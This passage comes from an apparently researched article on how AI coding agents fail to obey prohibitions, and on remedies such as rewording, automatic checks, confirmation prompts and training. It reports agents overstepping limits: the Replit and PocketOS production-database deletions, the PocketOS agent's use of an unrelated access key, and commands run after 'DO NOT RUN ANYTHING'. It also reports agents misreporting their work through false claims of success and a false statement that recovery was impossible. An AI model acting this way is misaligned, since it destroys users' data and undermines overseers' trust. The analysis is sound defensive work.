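16,118 episodes × 0.3833 ≈ 6,180 violated constraints

6,180 ÷ 20,574 sessions ≈ 0.30 per session

That is an average of three violations in every ten sessions. Since some sessions contain several, fewer than 30% of sessions contain any.

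Taking sarcasm or hints literally would probably count as misread intent instead. Including every episode of misread intent raises the limit to at most 0.51 per session. But in a typical episode, such as the endless scrolling one, the agent fills a gap in a vague request with something plausible, and endless scrolling is hardly the opposite of separate pages.

The true number of inversions is unknown but probably far below 0.30, because the category covers any instruction the developer stated, including prohibitions, lists of permitted options and required steps. Ignoring a request to reuse an existing to-do list, for example, is normally an omission rather than an inversion. Neither Tang and colleagues' data nor SWE-chat, the other large collection of coding sessions, records whether the broken instruction was a prohibition or a requirement.

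In *Harness-IF*, a laboratory study, prohibitions and maximums accounted for 20.8% of the rules that agents broke. If the same share held here, there would be about 1,290 broken prohibitions and maximums, or one for every 16 sessions. This is an illustration, not a reliable estimate, because real developers may well use a different mix of rules and complain more about some kinds than others.

The category is also applied more loosely than it is defined. In the published example of a violated constraint, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without passwords, and the agent repeatedly changed the cloud configuration in ways that destroyed the existing accounts or threatened to. The episode's description refers to a constraint that the agent "should have" inferred once the data loss was visible, and the published quotations contain no earlier instruction to leave the accounts alone.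 The failure was serious, but it did not begin with the agent ignoring an instruction not to do something.

The causes are also hard to determine from the logs. GPT-5.4 attributed 74% of the violated constraints to a failure to follow instructions, the label it was told to use when no more specific cause fit. It attributed only 5% to the agent's default behavior. That low share is weak evidence against the laboratory finding that agents fail more often on rules that oppose their defaults, because a log rarely shows what the agent would have done without the rule.

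Tang and colleagues didn't count the instructions that agents obeyed, so none of these figures is an inversion rate. A session may contain dozens of instructions, so the rate per instruction must be much lower than the rate per session.

### Errors that nobody mentions

Including errors that developers didn't complain about would raise the figures. Tang and colleagues couldn't count an unwanted edit if the developer undid it by hand or never noticed it. They think developers are more likely to object to violated constraints and overreach than to small coding mistakes, which they can fix themselves without complaining.

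Some violations come with a false report that makes them harder to notice. In 28% of the false reports, the agent had also violated a constraint. For example, it might say that it had met a condition when it hadn't. This happened in about 1,000 episodes, or one in six of the violated constraints, counting only those the developer found out about.

Evidence from ordinary chat suggests that people often don't point out errors. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 63% of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign of a problem.

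The 79% is hard to interpret because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain. In conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures went unmentioned. If developers also didn't mention half of all violated constraints, the ceiling would double to 0.60 per session, and the illustrative figure for broken prohibitions would double to about 0.12. The share of failures that go unmentioned in coding may be smaller, since Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were especially associated with software development, where users can often see that something doesn't work.

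The models in those conversations are very old, so Potts and Sudhof had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 answer the same messages from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. The test used a minimal setup instead of the full products, and no users responded to the answers, so it provides little evidence of how many of the remaining errors a user would catch.

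None of their categories is specific to inversions. The closest is the "silent mismatch", in which the model pursues a different goal from the user's but the answer looks plausible enough that neither the user nor the model remarks on it. This category might include an assistant that took a sarcastic compliment as praise, but it would also include one that wrote a formal poem for someone who wanted a funny one.

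Based on the intermediate labels, the kind of error may have changed. Fewer of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers made unstated assumptions about what the user wanted (10%, compared with 16% of the original answers), but more of them went beyond what the message asked for (28%, compared with 17%). Potts and Sudhof suggest that longer answers may explain the increase. In a chat, the user has to spend some time reading the extra material.

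### Most sessions succeed, with a lot of correcting

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of coding sessions with AI, which by September 2026 held almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the success of each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored at least 50. In a sample of 100 sessions rated by humans, 88 scored at least 50.

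In the sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back in about 46% of their messages, and the figure was 50.2% with interruptions included. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

The two results are compatible, because a developer can correct an agent ten times and still end up with working code. The 46% figure measures pushback, which isn't always a response to an error. Baumann and colleagues count a message as pushback if the user reports a bug, rejects the work, supplies missing information or changes the plan ("actually, let's do X instead"). The small model that sorted the messages also made mistakes. It agreed with human experts on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 cases.

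Tang and colleagues found a far lower rate in terminals, about 5 episodes per 100 messages, largely because of what they count. They treat several complaints about one mistake as a single episode, exclude cases where the user changed their mind, and only include mistakes that materially held up the work. The studies also aren't independent, since 5,785 of the 20,574 sessions come from an earlier release of SWE-chat.

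The success ratings may be too high. The recording tool links each session to code that the developer saves to the project, so if a developer discards everything, the session may never enter the collection. The average success score is 73.2. If discarded sessions made up 20% of the true total and each scored zero, the average would fall to 58.6. The sessions in SWE-chat also come from early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% come from the company that makes the recording tool.

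### What the errors cost

In 90.50% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, the developer lost time and trust in the agent, because the agent had to redo something or the developer had to check a claim that turned out to be false. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Among the few episodes with a logged ending, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91% and corrected itself unprompted in 3%.

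Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these, an agent did something it didn't have permission to do. In one, the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer hadn't saved to it, and in another it finalised a release without confirmation.

The figure of 11 is uncertain. GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of cases, its worst result on any label. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, they reported only that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes. That suggests such damage is rare, but it is also consistent with a number much higher than 11.

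Even a low rate of damage can produce many cases when millions of people use these tools. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, examined a sample of GitHub Copilot use from June 2026 that contained 13 million sessions. At a rate of 11 cases in 20,574 sessions, or about one in 1,900, that sample would include roughly 7,000 cases of damage that is hard to undo. The true number could be far from this, because Copilot's users and sessions may be quite different from those in the 20,574-session study. Only some of the cases would be inversions.

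### The Replit deletion

The best-known case of an agent doing what it was told not to do happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", and the agent's instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025). The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

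Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed Lemkin's account that the agent had deleted data from the live database, and called this unacceptable. The outcome was a clear inversion, because the user had prohibited all changes and the agent made a very large one.

The agent told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, the data could have been lost permanently.

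Lemkin also said that he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". He may have been referring to invented data and not to the deletion, because the remark in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows a description of a database of 4,000 invented people. He reported another breach of the freeze on July 20, seconds after he had posted that there was no way to enforce one.

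This was most likely an execution failure, since it is hard to see how an agent could read "no more changes" as permission to delete. But the news reports quote what the agent wrote afterwards, not its reasoning before the deletion, so we can't rule out that the instruction had dropped out of the text the model was working from, or that the model didn't treat a database command as a "change".

The agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking", but this is weak evidence of why it deleted the database. Lemkin had asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?", a question that already contained the confession. The day before, he had got the agent to write an apology for earlier mistakes. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, argues that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a bad idea in any case. The agent was also wrong about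 whether the database could be restored, which is another reason to doubt its explanation.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system.

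When the agent ran into a problem with login credentials, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used an access key it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key also allowed deletions. The volume contained the live database and its backups. Railway's system didn't require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

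The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that couldn't find their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy of its data. Railway later told Live Science that it had restored the data (*'I violated every principle I was given'*). According to Tom's Hardware, Railway has since made such deletions reversible for 48 hours.

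Crane describes this as an agent breaking its safety rules, and in a broad sense it did. But the most specific rule the agent later quoted prohibits destructive commands in *git*, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user requests them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent didn't do exactly what the rule forbade, though a sensible reader would see that the rule's purpose covers both. The other rule it quoted was never to guess.

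The agent therefore seems to have exceeded its instructions rather than reversed them. Nobody had told it to delete or keep that volume, and it wrote afterwards, "you never asked me to delete anything". Understanding the word "not" perfectly might not have prevented the deletion. If the agent really believed that the volume belonged only to the test system, as it later wrote, it misunderstood the system rather than the request.

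That belief comes from another confession, which Crane obtained by asking the agent to explain the deletion. Parts of it, such as the command the agent ran, can be checked, but the supposed guess about the test system can't, because Crane's post includes no reasoning from before the deletion. A model asked to explain its actions can write a plausible story from the record, whether or not the story describes what led to them. Live Science also points out that agents can be sycophantic, which makes an apology to an angry user even less informative.

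Crane's post mentions an earlier Cursor incident that is a much clearer inversion. In December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING." The agent acknowledged the instruction and immediately ran more commands. Because the acknowledgment came before the error, it is stronger evidence of an execution failure than either confession, although Crane reports it second-hand. The model may not be the only cause, since a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the enforcement of the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent to planning.

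## What makes these errors rarer?

The Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" could control only the wording of the request. The company that builds an agent can also use a program to block the action, and whoever trains the model can change how strongly it responds to "not".

### Asking for what you want

*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) gives users the usual advice to say what they want and keep "do not" for hard limits, such as a ban on destructive commands. Instead of "Do not make the answer verbose", it suggests asking for three bullets of under twenty words each. The tutorial doesn't test this advice. The suggested request is also more specific, so it might work better for that reason rather than because it avoids "not".

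Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested the effect of wording alone. They gave models 100 short tasks, each requiring an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and worded the length rule in six ways. A program counted the words. The table shows averages across 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Wording, for an eight-word answer | Answers of the right length |
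|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly eight words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words." | 50.1% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words." | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than eight words." | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than eight words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than eight." | 28.9% |

The plain request worked better than most of the negative ones, but the double negative worked just as well. The three most successful wordings all contain "exactly eight words", so a model could follow them by responding to that phrase and ignoring the negatives.

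Word order also matters. In a follow-up with nine models, success fell from 54.9% to 36.7% when the rule was reworded as "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight", which contains no negative. That is close to the 33.8% the same models scored with the worst "avoid" wording.

Negative wording lowered success rates more when the task was to use a given word exactly once. Six models succeeded 77% of the time with a positive instruction, 55% with "do not" and 44% with "avoid". They usually failed by leaving the word out. Perhaps the models applied "avoid" to the word itself, which would be a scope error. But when the task was to produce data in JSON, a strict format, "avoid" had the highest success rate (21%, against 13% for the positive wording).

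These results support asking directly for what you want. They are weaker evidence about real prohibitions, because Zhan and colleagues started with requirements and turned them into prohibitions, some of them very awkward. Rewording probably won't overcome a strong habit, since the models in Tang's coding tests usually kept their habits whether the rule was a requirement or a prohibition.

### Two remedies that rest on inference

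Rana suggests not naming the forbidden thing, since banning a word can make the model more likely to use it. A user could instead ban a whole category ("Do not mention any cities"), ask for general geographic terms, or describe the word by a rhyme. Rana left testing these alternatives to future work.

The ban raised the word's probability in 170 of the 624 failures. Even if leaving out the name prevented all 170 and caused no new failures, the failure rate would fall only from 25% of the 2,500 prompts to 18%. A ban on all cities is also less precise, because it rules out cities the user would have accepted. With an agent, the user can instead name what it may touch ("Delete files only in the temp folder"), which protects the old logs without mentioning them.

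The other remedy is to answer an agent's question with a full sentence, such as "Keep the backups", which avoids the ambiguity of a bare "yes". This adds only a few words, but its benefit is inferred from how people use "yes" rather than from a measured drop in errors.

### Repeating the rules

Developers can have their software restate the rules during a long task. Gamage recommends doing this at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3, and writes that restating the rules restores compliance. But none of the experiment's three conditions tested this, so that claim is also an inference.

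The intervals come from estimating when a model's compliance with the bullet-point ban drops to 50%. If compliance is c₁ at turn t₁ and c₂ at the next tested turn, t₂, then:

safe depth = t₁ + (c₁ − 0.5) ÷ (c₁ − c₂) × (t₂ − t₁)

With 20 extra tool descriptions in the conversation, Mistral obeyed the ban in 53% of reports at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13. By interpolation, its compliance fell to 50% at about turn 10.6.

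"Safe" is too generous a label for the point at which a model breaks the rule half the time. In ordinary conversations, Mistral already broke it in 27% of reports at turn 5, only three turns after reading the policy. The figure for Qwen is also a problem because it matches the data from conversations without the extra tool descriptions. With them, Qwen obeyed the ban in only 10% of reports at turn 5, so repeating the rule every 7 turns would probably be far too late.

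Repeating a rule may still work, since models in the *SEQUOR* test followed a newly stated rule about as well late in a conversation as at the start. It also adds little text, as Gamage's eight rules total fewer than 50 words. A developer could restate the relevant rule just before any risky action instead of after a fixed number of turns. Gamage found that the amount of text predicted failures but the number of turns didn't, which is another reason to avoid a fixed schedule.

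### Turning rules into automatic checks

A program can enforce a rule even if the model has misread or forgotten it. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a tool that builds such programs from the instruction files that developers already write for coding agents:

1. The tool splits the file into separate rules and keeps track of the headings, so that a rule under "Backend" applies only there.
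2. A language model rewrites each rule to make sense on its own, then sorts it by whether it concerns commands, code or the structure of the project.
3. A coding agent writes a short program to check each rule. Rules that need judgement go to a language model instead, which can only issue warnings.
4. While the agent works, the checks block forbidden commands before they run and report forbidden code. The agent sees the error message and can correct itself.

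Sharma tested this on 300 programming tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. In one condition the agent only had the rules in its prompt. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 also criticised its work.

| Condition | Final code broke no rule | Tasks solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 seconds |
| Rules and a critic model | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 seconds |
| Rules and automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 seconds |

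The checks cut the share of tasks with a violation from 33% to about 12%. They increased the average time by 29%, and the agent solved slightly more tasks with them.

But the same checks provided both the feedback and the score, so the agent was correcting its work until it passed the test used to grade it. When the critic model graded the final code, it flagged no problems in 30% of the code written with checks and 29% of the code written without them. Sharma thinks the critic was flagging other kinds of problems, which is plausible, but no independent measure confirms the improvement.

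The critic's 50.3% is doubtful too. The paper gives the same figures (151 clean results out of 300, with an average of 1.01 violations) for the automatic checks on that condition and for the critic's own verdict. One set is probably a copying error, so the table is poor evidence that a critic makes agents less compliant.

The checks also raise false alarms. People reviewed 384 violations that the checks had flagged in existing code and confirmed 83% of them. The tool also interprets vague rules strictly. For example, it treats "Use pnpm", which names a program for installing software packages, as a ban on three rival programs throughout the project. A false alarm can stop an agent from doing something the user wanted, which replaces a possible inversion with an omission.

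The checks eliminated all the violations involving commands, which matter most for a request like "Don't delete the old logs", and left only violations concerning code. But a check on one command doesn't stop an agent from getting the same result another way. For example, a block on destructive git commands would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Sharma says the tool is not a security barrier. It is safer not to give the agent permission for actions that could do serious damage.

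### Getting the agent to ask

An agent can also stop and ask when a request is ambiguous or the action is hard to undo. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this unprompted, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one version of each task, the agent should go ahead. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction or a high-stakes action, means it should refuse or ask a question.

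On average, the 17 models correctly went ahead in 80.6% of the clear tasks, where they should have, and correctly stopped in 59.1% of the tasks where they should have stopped. The remaining 19.4% of the clear tasks includes failed attempts as well as needless stops, so the rate of needless stops is below 19.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the pairs, getting both versions right in only 59.5% of them.

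In pairs where the model completed the clear version, the average model stopped for about 48% of the ambiguous instructions and 52% of the high-stakes actions. Counting only these pairs shows more directly whether a model noticed the problem. Agents were no more cautious when a task would change something (they stopped correctly 58.5% of the time) than when it only called for a report (61.8%).

Seven models stopped too late, cancelling a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it took the action or delivered the result and then told the user it had not done so.

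These models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026, which may do better. Even so, it seems unwise to let the model decide when to ask. A developer can have a program require confirmation before every deletion or payment, though Liu and colleagues didn't test such a rule. Its main drawback is that it takes up the user's time, and users who see too many requests may start approving them without reading.

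### Does reasoning first help?

Developers can often make a model reason step by step before it answers, which takes more time and computing. The evidence that this helps is mixed and mostly indirect.

Reasoning before answering seems to help models with interpretation. When they reasoned first, Grok 4.1 gave more consistent moral verdicts and Gemma 3 12B took sarcasm literally less often, though neither test isolated the effect of reasoning.

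Reasoning appears to help less when a model should refrain from answering or acting. Liu and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a set of 35,000 unanswerable questions. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solved the problem of models answering them anyway. Unanswerable questions differ from prohibitions, but coding agents can fail in a similar way. Kimi K3 edited a file after noting that the user had asked a question.

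### Training a stronger "not"

Yoon and colleagues designed a training method to strengthen the weak correction that "not" causes inside a model. The method strengthens the correction more when the model was more confident to begin with.

The method uses the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. For each pair of questions, it calculates a target score for every token:

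target = plain score + β × (negated score − plain score)

If β is 1, the target is the model's existing score for the negated question. A larger β exaggerates the change that "not" already causes. The method uses the smallest β that puts some other token ahead of the original answer by at least α × m. Here m is the original answer's lead on the plain question, and α is a number the researchers choose.

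Suppose α is 0.5 and the plain question gives "Madrid" a score of 10 and "Paris" a score of 6. The lead, m, is 4, so "Paris" must win by αm, or 2, when "not" is added. Adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 7, so "Madrid" is still ahead. Setting β to 2 doubles both changes, giving targets of 6 for "Madrid" and 8 for "Paris", which just meets the required margin. If "Madrid" had started at 12 and also dropped by 2, the required margin would be 3 and β would have to be 3.

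The model then trains to minimise:

loss = D(model's answers to negated questions, targets) + λ × drift on plain questions

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The last term penalises the model for changing its answers to ordinary questions, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on questions from PopQA and tested it on their other five datasets. They compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, with DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, and with unlikelihood training, which makes unwanted answers less probable.

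| Training | Changed its answer under negation | New answer was the right kind | Variety of answers | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| Yoon and colleagues' method | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.4% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 78.0% |

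The new method cut repeated answers from 53% to 15% with almost no loss of general ability. DPO and unlikelihood training also taught the model to avoid the original answer, but nearly half of the replacements were the wrong kind of thing. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly taught it a few stock answers, which worked unless the question ruled them out, in which case fine-tuning made the model *more* likely to repeat itself.

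The size of the improvement is uncertain because the reported figures conflict. Yoon and colleagues also split the results by whether the original answer was the model's top choice under negation. After training with their method, the model changed its answer in 40.2% of cases where it was the top choice and 67.1% of the other cases. Both rates are below 85%, so they can't average to that figure. Either the split covers different questions or one set of figures is wrong.

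The training and test questions are also all like "What is not the capital of Spain?", so it is unknown whether the method would make an agent better at obeying an instruction like "Don't delete the old logs."

Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, added two exercises to the training of BERT and RoBERTa, two small older models. In one, the model reads a sentence and predicts whether the next sentence will contain a negation. In the other, it judges whether a second sentence follows the first. For example, "It didn't display any images" fits after "The computer screen stayed blank", but "It displayed some images" doesn't. A program can make millions of such pairs from Wikipedia without human labels.

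Either exercise alone raised accuracy by 1.8 to 9.1 percentage points on CondaQA, a reading comprehension test whose passages contain negations. Performance on text without negation mostly changed little. A stricter score counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for the original passage and three edited versions. On that score, the smaller RoBERTa model rose from 2.4% to as much as 17.6%, a big improvement but still a poor result. The study doesn't show whether much larger chat models would benefit.

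### One instruction, three remedies

If a user tells an agent, "Don't email the client until I've checked the draft," the agent has to notice the "don't", remember it, and recognise when the user has finished checking.

The user could reword the instruction as "Save the email as a draft, show it to me, and stop there." This version doesn't mention sending and has no "don't" for the model to miss. It also needs no "until", because the user will give a separate instruction to send the email. But it relies on the model to stop after showing the draft, and the model may tend to complete the task by sending the email.

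The developer could add an automatic check to the email tool that rejects any message to the client unless the user has approved that exact text, so a draft changed after approval would need approval again. The check works even if the model has forgotten the instruction, but it may also block an unrelated message to the same client.

Before sending, the program shows the user the draft for confirmation, with two buttons, "Send to client" and "Keep as draft". These labels avoid the ambiguity of "yes". The program has to trigger this step, because an agent that no longer follows the rule may also skip the confirmation.

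The table shows what each remedy should catch when used alone. These are predictions from how the remedies work, not test results.

| Failure | What happens | Rewording | Automatic check | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | The agent loses the "don't" and sends the email at once | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Answer-matching | The agent asks "Shouldn't I send it yet?" and misreads "Yes" | No | Yes | Yes |
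| Attitude | The agent takes "Perfect, you got her name wrong" as approval | No | Yes | Yes |
| Force | The agent takes "Is it ready to go?" as an order to send | No | Yes | Yes |
| Execution | The agent understands the rule but sends the email forty steps later | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Omission | The agent never writes the draft | Probably | No | No |

The check and the confirmation work best together because the check needs a signal that the user has approved the text, and the "Send to client" button provides one. Neither can make the agent write the email. Rewording the request helps with that because the new wording explicitly asks for the draft, which the original sentence only mentions in passing.
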